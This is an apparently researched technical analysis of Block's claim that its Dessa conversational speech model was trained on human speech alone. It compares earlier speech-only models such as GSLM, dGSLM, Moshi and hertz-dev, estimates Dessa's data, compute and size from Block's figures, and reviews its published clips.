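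Pipelines can also be cheaper. xAI's *Grok Voice* page listed live transcription at $0.20 an hour and synthesis at $15 per million characters. A system that talks for half of an hour-long call, at 150 words a minute, produces about 27,000 characters, which would cost about 40 cents to synthesize. Transcription and synthesis together would cost roughly 60 cents for the hour, before the cost of the text language model. The same page listed real-time conversation at $3 an hour.

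Pipelines also used to have an advantage in noisy conditions. In Billa's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points at judging whether a remark was positive or negative when background chatter was as loud as the speaker, while the best pipeline lost 2.6. Newer speech-to-speech models may have removed that advantage. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0*, Grok Voice 2.0 transcribed short phrases more accurately than two leading speech recognition programs, and the gap grew to about tenfold in noisy settings.

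The most durable advantage of transcribing speech first is that people can read what happened. One of Billa's test questions asked where a "mountie" might be taking the subway. The speech recognition program wrote "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and the pipeline answered New York instead of Toronto. Ultravox misheard the word the same way and gave the same wrong answer, but while the pipeline's mistake is obvious from its transcript, Ultravox produced no transcript to check.

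Speech-to-speech models can also supply a written record. Cloudflare's *Grok Voice* documentation shows the model returning transcriptions along with its audio. These transcripts are good enough for searching old calls, but they explain the model's replies less well than a pipeline's transcript, which is exactly what its language model received, because they may differ from whatever in the sound shaped the reply. A pipeline's developer can also check a written answer and block it before anyone hears it, which is much harder with a full-duplex model that chooses its words a fraction of a second before it says them.

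Dessa lacks all of these advantages, at least in the form Block describes. Block added the subtitles to the clips on its page afterward. A business that wanted records of what Dessa told its customers would have to run speech recognition on the recordings, which would bring back one stage of the pipeline.

### Whether a model has to do without text

Even if the first three premises were always true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because they only count against systems that *replace* speech with text. A developer can also train a model on both, so that it learns prosody from the recordings and facts and reasoning from the writing, without losing any of the information in the recordings.

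SpaceXSI released Grok Voice 3.0 on 14 October 2026, nine days before Block announced Dessa. 爱范儿 contrasts the two models, describing Grok as one of the mainstream commercial models that combine a language model's reasoning in text with a native ability to handle speech. xAI says its Grok Voice models reason while they speak, so the extra reasoning adds no delay. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI*, about an earlier version, says a single model takes in vocal cues and produces expressive speech, including laughs, whispers and sighs.

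The combination performs well on practical measures. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 98.5% on a test of spoken reasoning and 97% on Full-Duplex-Bench. Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*, gives its overall score as 86.9, ahead of GPT-Live-1 at 83.2 and Gemini 3.8 Live at 82.6, although GPT-Live-1 kept a narrow lead on difficult support calls. Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day for the satellite internet service Starlink and resolves roughly 70% of them without a human.

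So a model can learn from text and still converse quickly and naturally. It is less clear whether Grok understands tone. The overall score combines reasoning, task success and the preferences of people comparing live calls, none of which separately tests for recognition of sarcasm or stress. A customer-service model could score very well on all three while missing vocal cues such as sighs.

Block's conclusion also depends on the premise that learning from text makes a model worse at using the voice, and by enough to outweigh the knowledge it gains. This is plausible. Chen, Guo and colleagues suspect that audio models favor words because developers usually build them by adapting text language models, which were trained only on words. If that is right, a model like Dessa would not start with that preference. Bartelds and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that the part of the model that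 processes sound loses vocal detail before the language model receives it. Banerjee and colleagues' results count against this explanation in the case of gender, because the language model received that detail intact and did not use it.

But further training can correct a model's tendency to favor words, at least for stress. Yosha and colleagues started with Qwen2-Audio, which is built on a text language model and scored 53.2% on their benchmark, barely above guessing. They trained it further on about 17,000 synthetic recordings in which stress changes the meaning, together with some of its original tasks. Its score rose to 86.2%, and on a second set of recordings, by four other speakers, it rose from 51.4% to 87.6%. That is close to human accuracy, so the earlier failure apparently had more to do with a lack of training on stress than with the model's training on text.

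Stress is only one part of prosody, and choosing between two written meanings is far easier than responding well in conversation. A fair test of training without text would compare two models trained on the same recordings, one of which was also trained on text, and measure how well each handles tone and how much each knows. Block has not published such a comparison for Dessa.

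## Learning to talk from sound alone

Block has not published its method, but other groups have been training models on speech without text since at least 2021 and have explained how. Their results help to identify what is new in Block's claim and show which parts of it would be hardest to achieve.

### Turning sound into tokens

A computer stores a recording as a list of measurements, often 24,000 per second. Predicting these one at a time would be very slow, so most researchers first convert the sound into a much shorter sequence of audio tokens.

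An audio codec is one way to turn speech into tokens. *Moshi* (2024), Kyutai's paper introducing its model of the same name, describes a codec called Mimi that cuts speech into 80-millisecond slices and represents each slice with eight tokens. Each token can take 2,048 values. A second of speech becomes 100 tokens, from which Mimi can rebuild the sound, including the character of the speaker's voice.

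Researchers can also use a self-supervised encoder, a model that learns from recordings without labels. HuBERT, a common choice, learns by predicting what kind of sound belongs in each hidden part of a recording. Researchers then sort the encoder's internal signals into perhaps 100 groups and use the group numbers as tokens. Even without labels, the groups correspond loosely to the sounds of speech. The tokens leave out most of what makes a voice individual, so a separate decoder has to supply a voice when it turns them back into sound.

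Either way, a recording becomes a sequence of tokens u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and the model learns to estimate how probable the sequence is:

P(u₁, …, uₙ) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the token at position *i*. The vertical bar means "given", so P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) is the probability of a token given all the earlier ones. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 to the tokens of a three-token recording, the probability of the whole recording is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.04. Training adjusts the weights to make real recordings more probable. The two-stream prediction in full-duplex models works on the same principle.

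Block has not said whether Dessa uses tokens, and a speech model can work without them. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) describes models from Apple that do. Given ten seconds of speech, they generate the next thirty by gradually refining random noise.

### Why speech is harder to learn from than text

Speech takes many more tokens than text. People say about three words a second in conversation, and Ramapuram and colleagues estimate that a text language model needs about four tokens for those words. Mimi uses 100 tokens for each second of speech. Encoders like HuBERT use fewer, at 25 or 50 a second, but that is still many more than text needs, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained speech models with a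 limit of 2,050 tokens, or 82 seconds of talk. A text language model with the same limit could take in about eight and a half minutes of the same conversation. If a caller gives a name at the start and the other person gets it wrong two minutes later, the speech model cannot learn that this was a mistake.

The Mimi codec compresses speech to roughly 46 bytes a word, perhaps eight times as much as text. Block's statement that a spoken word takes thousands of times more bytes than a written one is about right for raw audio, before compression.

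The variety of speech is harder to remove. As Block points out, a sentence never sounds exactly the same twice. The word "Tuesday" is always spelled the same way, but recordings of it vary in pitch, speed, accent and background noise. A text language model can identify a repeated word by its spelling, while a speech model has to learn to recognize every word from its varying sounds.

There is also a trade-off between capturing sound detail and capturing meaning. In early tests, the Mimi token meant to represent the words had an error rate of 23.3% at telling apart similar sounds such as "beg" and "bag". Kyutai trained it to imitate WavLM, a self-supervised encoder, which cut the error rate to 6.5% but lowered listeners' ratings of the rebuilt sound from 65.9 to 57.8 out of 100. Kyutai recovered most of the quality by separating that token from the other seven, which raised the error rate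 to 8.1%. When training Moshi, Kyutai also had to give this token 100 times the weight of each of the others to make the model's speech more intelligible.

Many speech-only projects have avoided this conflict by discarding tone and voice to focus the model on words. If Dessa really detects sarcasm and a cracking voice from the sound, Block can't have done this and would have had to solve a harder version of the problem than most earlier projects did.

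### The first models without text

In *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (2021), Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory set out to build a language model that never used text. They hoped such models could one day serve languages such as Igbo and Swiss German, which have little written material or no widely used standard spelling. Their system, usually known as GSLM, joined a self-supervised encoder, a model that predicts tokens and a decoder. The token-predicting model learned from 6,000 hours of English audiobooks.

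GSLM produced recognizable English words and short stretches of plausible grammar, but its speech made little sense. One clip included the words "finally we ought to have a strong plan a without positively". When the researchers restricted the model to the most likely tokens, it produced "bravos recordings are in the public domain", a version of a notice that must have appeared in many of its training audiobooks.

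Raters scored clips from this version higher than these samples might suggest, giving them 3.65 out of 5 for grammar and meaning. They gave the best version 4.01, almost the same as the 4.02 they gave genuine text. People apparently judge short clips much more leniently when the delivery is fluent, and they could be judging Dessa's published clips the same way.

The team also encountered the conflict between sound and meaning. Raising the number of HuBERT groups from 100 to 200 made the rebuilt speech clearer, but the model picked a real word over an invented one about five percentage points less often.

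A year later, much of the same team moved from audiobooks to conversation. *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) describes dGSLM, a model trained on a collection of more than 16,000 English telephone calls called Fisher, which records each speaker on a separate track. Fisher has about 2,000 hours of audio and 12 million words, which is tiny compared with the data used to train text language models.

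To test dGSLM, the researchers gave it ten seconds of a real call and had it continue both sides for another twenty. They compared it with a speech pipeline whose text language model was trained on transcripts of the same calls. Raters scored each continuation out of 5.

| Source of the conversation | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 3.70 | 2.48 |
| Speech pipeline | 2.38 | 2.70 |
| Real calls | 4.23 | 4.21 |

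The speech-only model sounded far more natural than the pipeline and made only slightly less sense, although neither made much. In a related test it laughed 3.6 times a minute, the same rate as the people in the real calls, while the pipeline never laughed. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a model can learn the timing of conversation from a fairly small amount of data. They blamed the lack of sense on the small training set and on tokens that divided speech too finely.

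Staying on a subject for several minutes would be a greater achievement for Dessa than the well-placed laughs and backchannels in its clips. Those are charming, but a model trained on 2,000 hours of telephone calls could already produce them in 2022.

### Moshi's inner monologue

Kyutai's Moshi could hold a live conversation by 2024, but it relied heavily on text. Kyutai first trained a text language model, Helium, on 2.1 trillion tokens. Starting from Helium's weights, it then trained Moshi on 7 million hours of audio, mixing in batches of plain text to preserve what the model had learned from text. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists Moshi among the models that combine speech and text.

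Moshi also uses text while it talks. In each 80-millisecond slice, it first predicts any written word that is due, then the matching sound. Kyutai calls this the "inner monologue". It covers only Moshi's own words, because transcribing the user in real time would have been difficult and required a separate speech recognition program.

To find out how much the monologue contributed, Kyutai trained a version without it and asked both versions spoken questions from three general-knowledge quizzes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

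| Model | Web Questions | LlaMA Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 1.5 | 4.0 | not tested |
| Moshi without the monologue | 9.2 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| Moshi | 26.6 | 62.3 | 22.8 |
| Helium, with written questions | 32.3 | 75.0 | 56.4 |

Accuracy roughly tripled with the monologue, which added almost no computation. In a separate test, versions of the model continued a three-second recording. The transcript of what they said was 602 characters long without the monologue and 1,920 with it. Weak speech models tend to trail off into silence, so longer output is usually a good sign.

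These tests removed the monologue but probably not the rest of Moshi's training on text, so a truly speech-only model might do worse. Kyutai trained one from random weights on audio alone, but tested only its command of English. It rated real words above invented ones 74.8% of the time and correct grammar above incorrect grammar 59.9% of the time. A version that started from Helium's weights and then trained on audio alone scored 74.3% and 58.9%, so the head start from text made no useful difference on these tests.

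*Moshi* suggests that text matters much more for answering questions than for telling good English from bad. Block says Dessa "knows a surprising amount", but without a score on quizzes like these, nobody outside the company can say whether it would answer 10% or 60% of the questions correctly.

### hertz-dev and its two starting points

Standard Intelligence, then a team of four people in San Francisco, released hertz-dev in the same period. The company's *An Open Base Model for Conversational Speech* explains the design. A codec describes each eighth of a second of sound with 32 numbers. The first 32 layers of the main model predict a rough code for the next sound, mostly its phonetic content, and the last eight fill in the detail. The company measured a delay of 120 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card and published a recording of a live conversation between the model and a person.

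Standard Intelligence called hertz-dev "audio-only", but one version started from a language model trained on text. The company's original page lists checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, for the part that predicts the rough code. One started from a language model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and another started from random weights and learned entirely from audio. The company says its method "effectively learns linguistics" from either starting point, which agrees with Kyutai's result, but it gives no scores.

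The full-duplex version came from further training. The page doesn't specify the starting point for that training, the amount of audio, or whether training the rough code to represent phonetics involved any written labels.

### How quickly speech models improve

None of these early models came close to a text language model in command of language, and researchers wanted to know whether more data and computing power would close the gap. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 speech models, the largest with 823 million parameters, and compared their progress with that of a family of text language models. In both cases skill followed a power law:

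Q ∝ C^γ

*Q* is the score on a language test, *C* is the computing power used for training, and γ measures how quickly the score rises. On grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech.

The ratio between the two is 3.14, and it acts on an exponent, so a gain in grammar that takes a text language model ten times as much computing power takes a speech model 10^3.14, or about 1,400, times as much. The same calculation gives about 500 times for choosing a sensible end to a story and 36 times for choosing an ending on the right topic. This is the basis for the much-repeated finding that speech models improve "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly". The multiple is smaller for smaller gains. If a text model has to double its computing power for a gain in grammar, a speech model has to increase its own about ninefold.

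Cuervo and Marxer considered their projections optimistic, partly because gains tend to slow as scores approach their ceiling. Ramapuram and colleagues think the projections may be too pessimistic, because Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every scale. This can hold back the larger models and make scaling look less efficient than it is.

Later speech-only models are a good deal better. In the standard tests, a model should give the better of two recordings a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The text language model worked from written versions of the recordings.

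| Model | Training data | Real word | Correct grammar | Ending on topic | Sensible ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM (2021) | 6,000 hours | 64.8 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
| Cuervo and Marxer's best (2024) | 160,000 hours | – | 61.3 | 78.0 | 56.7 |
| Moshi, audio-only version (2024) | 7 million hours | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| GSLM2 (2026) | 6 million hours | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |
| Pythia, a text language model | 300 billion text tokens | – | 80.0 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
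| People | – | – | – | 90.2 | 79.9 |

*GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, November 2026), which appeared shortly after Dessa, argues that earlier models failed partly because they squeezed speech into a single stream of tokens. Its encoder produces six streams, some better at separating individual sounds and others at recognizing whole words. Higuchi and colleagues estimate that matching a text language model trained on the transcripts would take about 10,000 times as much data with the previous encoder and about 100 times as much with GSLM2.

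With a better method, a smaller version of GSLM2 trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks beat the audio-only Moshi on all four tests, using less than a hundredth of the audio. This makes it more plausible that a small lab with a good idea could get far on modest resources, as Block says it did. But GSLM2 was not designed to preserve prosody, so the result doesn't show that a model that also has to learn tone could do as well with so little audio.

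Apple's result is less encouraging for Block. Ramapuram and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced emotional speech in several languages and with several speakers, but could not stay coherent for long. They concluded that making such models bigger was impractical with current data and computing power without a better way to represent speech, a new kind of model, or the use of text. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) uses text by training a speech model to match a text language model's predictions, and reports that this improves factual answers.

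Dessa would be an exception to Apple's conclusion if it can stay coherent through long conversations, but short clips can't show whether it does. The scaling studies don't prove that Block is exaggerating either, because the standard tests are a poor guide to how well a model converses. When Higuchi and colleagues ran them on NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, a capable full-duplex model, it scored only 65.4% on spotting invented words and 54.9% on grammar, about the same as GSLM. Moshi's word score fell from 72.6% to 63.0% during the training that turned it into a conversational assistant, yet Kyutai noticed no loss of vocabulary or clarity in its speech.

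### What "no text, no pretrained models" could mean

Read strictly, Block's phrase means that every trained part of Dessa started from random weights and learned only from recorded speech, and that no tool trained on text helped choose or prepare the recordings. Read loosely, it means only that the main model started from random weights and never received text, so other programs, including pretrained ones, might have prepared its data.

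*MOSS-Speech* (2025) is subtitled "Towards True Speech-to-Speech Models Without Text Guidance", but its model is built on a text language model. The researchers froze the text model's weights during the first stage of speech training to protect what it had learned. "Without text guidance" evidently describes only how the model speaks, since it learned language from text.

The most likely complication for Dessa is a separately trained codec. If Block trained the codec itself on nothing but speech, no text was involved. The codec would still be literally "pretrained", because its training finished before the main model's began, but few people would object to that. If Block instead downloaded Mimi, which was trained partly to imitate WavLM, Dessa would depend on two pretrained models. It could still count as speech-only, because WavLM was trained on sound, but Block's own wording would be false.

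Filtering recordings by transcript violates the strict reading of "trained only on human speech" but not the loose one. Apple's team ran its collection through Whisper, a speech recognition program, and for its scaling study kept only long recordings in which at least 99% of the speech was English. Whisper was trained on speech paired with text, but a model learns almost nothing about English grammar from the removal of French recordings. It would be more troubling if a text language model read the transcripts and kept only the sensible conversations, because that model's choices would shape what the speech model learned.

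Block may also have needed a program to separate the speakers, because most recordings of conversation mix them together. Kyutai used PyAnnote, a program that detects who is speaking when, to split its 7 million hours of audio. Such a program tracks voices without needing to recognize words, so using one would be compatible with "no text". It would contradict a strict reading of "no pretrained models" unless Block had trained it from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues used only the timings from Fisher's transcripts, not the words, to find the passages where someone was talking.

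Synthetic speech is a more serious problem because it can begin as text. Of the 160,000 hours in Cuervo and Marxer's training data, 72,000 were simple machine-written stories read aloud by a speech synthesizer. They class their models as speech-only because the models received only sound, but almost half of that sound began as text. Block's statement that it used "nothing but human conversation" rules out synthetic speech. Apple's largest model didn't learn from sound alone either, because its input first passes through a frozen part of Whisper, a model that learned from text.

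Block's claim that Dessa was trained only on human speech would be slightly inexact if Block had used a home-made codec, a language filter or a program for separating voices. It would be misleading only if Dessa had learned some of its language from text, through weights taken from another model, scripted speech or a filter that selected recordings by what people said.

### Whether Dessa is the first

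Block's claim to a "world's first" has three conditions: speech-only training, live conversation and realism. Earlier models met some of them.

| Model | Speech-only training | Live conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| dGSLM (2022) | Yes, apart from the timings in the transcripts | No |
| Moshi, audio-only version (2024) | Yes, though its codec imitates a pretrained speech model | No |
| Moshi, as released (2024) | No | Yes |
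| hertz-dev (2024) | One version, but possibly not the full-duplex one | Yes |
| Dessa (2026) | Yes, according to Block | Yes |

Judged only by its training, dGSLM preceded Dessa by more than four years. Its encoder, main model and decoder all learned from the Fisher calls, so it comes close to meeting even the strict definition. But nobody could talk with it, because it generated both sides of a call. It probably could not have worked live anyway, since encoders of this kind usually need later sound before they can encode what came earlier, as *Moshi* explains.

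Standard Intelligence's model is the more difficult precedent for Block's claim. If the live recording used the version that started from random weights, then a speech-only model was already talking with people in 2024, and only the word "realistic" would separate Dessa from it. If it used the version that started from a language model, Block's claim is much safer. Standard Intelligence could settle the question by saying which version it recorded.

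Block's wording therefore excludes dGSLM only because of the word "live", and perhaps hertz-dev only because of "realistic". Nguyen and colleagues scored naturalness and meaning separately, which is a sensible way to measure realism. Raters could score Dessa, hertz-dev and recorded human calls on the same two scales without knowing which was which.

The claim is probably true if "realistic" means that listeners would often mistake the conversation for one between two people, because nobody has published evidence that an earlier speech-only model was that good. But the claim is about quality, and other people first had the idea of learning conversation from sound alone and showed that it could work.

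### The comparison with babies

Block's comparison of Dessa with babies has a precedent. In 2021 Lakhotia and colleagues cited young children as proof that a learner can acquire language without text. That's a fair argument, but it doesn't show that recordings are enough, because a child has much more than sound to learn from.

A toddler who hears "cup" can usually see the cup, reach for it and ask for it, and somebody will respond. Higuchi and colleagues mention a school of thought in which language builds on what a learner has already discovered by perceiving the world and acting in it. By Block's account, Dessa learned by listening to other people's conversations. A recording of someone saying "put it over there" doesn't reveal what "it" is or where "there" is.

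Children also learn to talk from far less speech than most of these models. In April 2026, Ramapuram and colleagues put the language skills of speech-only models at about the level of a three- to four-year-old. A child turning four has been alive for about 35,000 hours and was asleep for many of them. The largest GSLM2 model trained on 6 million hours of speech, about 170 times as long as the child has been alive.

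## What Block's figures imply about data, computing power and size

Block has published four rough figures about Dessa. With a few assumptions, they give estimates of how much speech the model learned from, how much computing power its training took and how large it is. The estimates span wide ranges, but some of them change how impressive Block's figures sound.

### Hours of speech

Block says Dessa learned from "hundreds of times fewer words" than text language models, without saying which ones. If the text model learned from 10 trillion words, a round figure for a large recent one, and "hundreds" means 100 to 900, Dessa learned from about 11 to 100 billion words. At 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour, that is between 1.2 million and 11 million hours of speech. The lower figure is about 35 times the number of hours in a child's first four years.

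The assumed speaking pace affects the estimate modestly. The Fisher telephone calls contain only about 6,000 words an hour, and at that rate the estimate rises by half. The choice of text model matters more. Kyutai's Helium was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 trillion words. If Block meant a model like that, Dessa's share would be only 0.2 to 1.8 million hours.

The table compares the main estimate with the amounts of audio other developers have disclosed. Kyutai's *moshika pytorch bf16*, the information page for one version of Moshi, lists the 7 million hours. All the word counts except Fisher's are based on an assumed 9,000 words an hour.

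| Training audio | Hours | Words | Times fewer than 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM (Fisher calls) | 2,000 | 12 million | 830,000 |
| Cuervo and Marxer's best model | 160,000 | 1.4 billion | 7,000 |
| Dessa, low estimate | 1.2 million | 11 billion | 900 |
| GSLM2 | 6 million | 54 billion | 185 |
| Moshi, audio only | 7 million | 63 billion | 160 |
| Dessa, high estimate | 11 million | 100 billion | 100 |

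Speech models always use far fewer words than text models because an hour of talk contains so few. The figure Block presents as a sign of efficiency therefore does not show that Dessa used little data for a speech model. Its training data was probably of the same order as Moshi's or GSLM2's, and several times larger than Cuervo and Marxer's. The achievement would be greater if the amount were near the bottom of the range, because Dessa would then have learned to converse from about a sixth of Moshi's audio and none of its text.

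Block also doesn't say whether it counted each recording once. Developers often train on the same data repeatedly. *Moshi* describes one stage of Kyutai's training that used 10,000 batches of 40 minutes from the Fisher calls. That is about 6,700 hours of training from 2,000 hours of recordings, so the model went through each call more than three times on average. If Block counted repeats, its collection could be several times smaller than the estimate.

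### Bytes per word

Block's second quantity, that a spoken word takes "thousands of times more bytes" than a written one, is easy to check. At 150 words a minute, a word lasts 0.4 seconds. A common recording format takes 24,000 measurements a second and stores each in two bytes, so the word occupies

0.4 × 24,000 × 2 = 19,200 bytes.

The same word in text takes about 6 bytes, for five letters and a space, so the spoken version takes 3,200 times as much data. The ratio falls to about 2,100 at the 16,000 measurements a second that hertz-dev uses, and to about 1,100 at telephone quality, so Block's statement holds for most recordings anyone would train on.

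Block's first two quantities together imply that Dessa's raw training data was roughly 4 to 32 times larger than the text model's. Dessa learned from 100 to 900 times fewer words, but each word took 3,200 times as many bytes. Under the same assumptions, Dessa had about 200 to 1,900 terabytes of sound, compared with 60 terabytes of text for the text model.

An audio codec removes most of those bytes, though. At this pace, Mimi's 1,100 bits a second come to 55 bytes a word, about 9 times as much as plain text. (The earlier figure of 46 assumed faster talk.) Text can be compressed too. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, and a word needs about one and a third tokens, so a word takes about 2.5 bytes. Compressed speech therefore takes about 22 times as many bytes as compressed text.

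Almost all of that remaining excess encodes the voice. One in every eight Mimi tokens carries the words, and these tokens take up only about 7 bytes per word, close to the size of the written word. The other 48 bytes encode what *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), a paper about a Hindi version of Moshi, calls "acoustic detail", such as pitch, breath and the speaker's identity.

Block could still be right to call the problem "brutal". A model that works directly on raw sound has to handle something like the full ratio. Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs* describes a test of this approach, in which every measurement was treated as a token. That turned 1,000 hours of audiobooks into 53 gigabytes of data, or roughly 6,000 tokens a word. A model with 151 million parameters, trained on this data, babbled and often got stuck making a crackling noise. This result is a reason to compress the sound first, as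 nearly everyone does. If Dessa has a codec to do that, the added difficulty was much closer to 22 times than to 3,200 times, plus the variety in how people say the same word, which byte counts don't measure.

### One rack of processors

Block says it trained Dessa on "only **one** NVIDIA GB200 NVL72", a liquid-cooled rack in which, according to NVIDIA, 72 graphics processors act as a single giant processor.

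NVIDIA rates the rack at 360 petaflops, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, with the 16-bit numbers common in training. This rating applies only when the chips skip zeros in a particular pattern, which is rarely possible in ordinary training. The summary sheet *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 180 petaflops without skipping zeros. That agrees with SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, which lists 2,500 teraflops for each processor.

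The total computation is the speed multiplied by the time. Block has not disclosed how long training took, so the table covers runs of 30 and 180 days. Processors spend part of any training run waiting for data and for each other, so the last column assumes 40% of the rated speed.

| Length of training | Calculations at full rated speed | Estimate at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.7 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
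| Six months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

Training with 8-bit numbers, as some developers do, could double all four figures.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish how much computation they use to train their models, which makes it hard to compare Dessa with a leading text model of 2026. NVIDIA's page gives a rough indication of the scale. To advertise the rack's training speed, the company projects how fast 456 racks would train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. A cluster of that size would complete Dessa's month of computation in under two hours.

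Helium, the text model behind Moshi, allows a more exact comparison, although it dates from 2024 and was small even then. A standard rule of thumb puts training computation at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. With 7 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, Helium took about 8.8 × 10²² calculations. Block's rack could do that in two weeks at 40% of its rated speed. Over one to six months it could do 2 to 13 times as much, so "only one" rack is still more computing power than a respectable text model needed two years earlier.

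The rack also has ample computing power for the amount of speech estimated above. Suppose Dessa has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 11 million hours, the high estimate. If it is built like Moshi, whose large main part runs once for each 80-millisecond slice while a much smaller part handles the individual tokens, then *D* is about 500 billion and training the main part takes 2.1 × 10²² calculations. The rack would need between three and four days. A less efficient design that ran the whole model for each of 100 tokens a second would need about four weeks. The speech would also fit in the rack's memory. Compressed at Mimi's rate, 11 million hours take up 5.5 terabytes, and the rack has 17 terabytes of memory attached to its ordinary processors alone.

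Block's statement is believable but less remarkable than the bold type suggests. The main uncertainty is what "train" covers. Developers usually run many failed or partial experiments before the run that produces the final model, and they may prepare the recordings on other machines. The project used little computing power if one rack handled all of that work, but it could have used many times more if the rack handled only the final run.

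### The size of the model

To hold a live conversation on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, Dessa would have to run faster than real time on it. If it does, the laptop's memory limits how big the model can be.

In each pass, the chip has to read every weight the model uses from memory. The largest possible number of parameters is therefore

N = B / (r × b),

where *B* is the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read each second), *r* is the number of passes a second and *b* is the number of bytes each weight takes up. The faster version of the M4 Max reads 546 gigabytes a second. Developers usually store weights in 16 bits, or two bytes, but often shrink them to 4 bits to fit a model on a laptop. The estimates below are in billions of parameters.

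| Passes each second | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 (one for each 80-millisecond slice) | 22 | 87 |
| 100 (one for each audio token) | 2.7 | 11 |

The slower version of the chip reads 410 gigabytes a second, which lowers every figure by a quarter. Laptops with that version have 36 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system uses some of it, so the largest models in the table would hardly fit.

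A bound that runs from 2.7 to 87 billion parameters is too loose to be much use, and actual software falls well short of it. daily.dev summarizes a test in which a developer shrank NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter PersonaPlex from 16.7 gigabytes to 5.3 and ran it on an M2 Max, a chip two generations older than the M4 Max. Each step took 68 milliseconds, just inside the 80 available. The M2 Max can read 400 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once should take 13 milliseconds. The other 55 went on calculation, on the smaller part of the model that produces the tokens one after another, and on overheads. Scaling this result up to the faster M4 Max suggests a practical limit of about 11 billion parameters for a model of the same design with 4-bit weights. This is a better guess than the theoretical bound, but it assumes that Dessa resembles PersonaPlex, and nobody outside Block knows whether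 it does.

Dessa could also be larger than any of these figures if it uses only some of its weights in each pass, as TML-Interaction-Small does. The laptop would then have to store all the weights but read only a fraction of them each time. An M4 Max with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most Apple offers, could hold at most 256 billion parameters at 4 bits. Block's statement doesn't set a minimum size. The M4 Max requirement doesn't show that Dessa has more than 7 billion parameters, even though a model of that size kept up on an older chip, because Block may have left Dessa's weights at 16 bits or not tested cheaper machines.

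Dessa is not the first model of its kind to run on a laptop. Kyutai reported that Moshi ran on a MacBook Pro with 4-bit weights, and Standard Intelligence needed only a consumer graphics card to run hertz-dev. Running on a laptop does mean that Dessa is far smaller than the biggest text models. Smaller models have less room to store facts, so factual recall is a natural thing to test.

### Efficiency and scale

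The number of training words is a poor measure of how efficiently a model learns unless the models being compared learned the same things. Block partly concedes this by noting that text language models also have to learn programming languages. They also learn law, chemistry and dozens of human languages. A developer who wanted only small talk in English could use far fewer than 10 trillion words.

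For a fairer test, Block could transcribe Dessa's own recordings, train a text language model on increasingly large portions of the transcripts, and see how many words it needs to match Dessa's score on a quiz or a test of grammar. The one comparable estimate, by Higuchi and colleagues, is that GSLM2 needs about 100 times as much data as a text model trained on transcripts, which suggests the opposite of Block's claim. If Dessa is similar, models need less data to learn from text whatever text can teach, and Dessa's advantage must lie in timing and tone.

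Block's figures also don't show whether a larger Dessa would be much better, because they describe only one model. Cuervo and Marxer needed more than 50 models to estimate how fast speech models improve, and their answer was discouraging. Block may have found a method that improves faster, or one that works well at this size but stops improving beyond it. It could find out by training smaller versions. By the same arithmetic as before, one with a billion parameters and 1.2 million hours of speech would occupy the rack for less than half a day, even with the less efficient design. Block may well have trained several small versions on the way to this one, in which case it already has some of the results it would need.

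## The published conversations and how people responded

The recordings on Block's page and on X are the only public evidence of what Dessa is like to talk with. In them, Dessa sounds very much like a person, but it also strays from the subject, mixes up names and misses the end of a game.

### The six clips on Block's page

Block gives each clip a title and a short caption. The player keeps the two speakers on separate, synchronized tracks, so it is easier to check who made a sound and when. The subtitles are useful but can mislead, because mumbled speech seems clearer to someone reading the words. A skeptical listener can avoid this effect by hearing each clip once without looking at the screen.

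| Clip | What happens | Block's comment | What a listener can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about the release | Dessa laughs mid-sentence, and speaks louder when the other person asks it to | Other models laugh "on cue", and nobody taught Dessa to speak up | When the laugh starts, and how much louder the voice gets |
| Remembering a movie | A woman forgets a film title and Dessa supplies it | Dessa knows "a surprising amount" | Whether the title fits what she was describing |
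| An anniversary surprise | Dessa gasps "oh my god" under its breath, then responds tearfully | It "sounds like teary gratitude" | Whether the gasp comes at the right moment |
| Expressive conversation | Dessa varies its pitch and pace | "Huge range in intonation and speed" | The size of the range, using free software |
| Life advice | Dessa talks with someone about life advice | It "sounds genuinely empathetic" | Whether the words address that person's problem |
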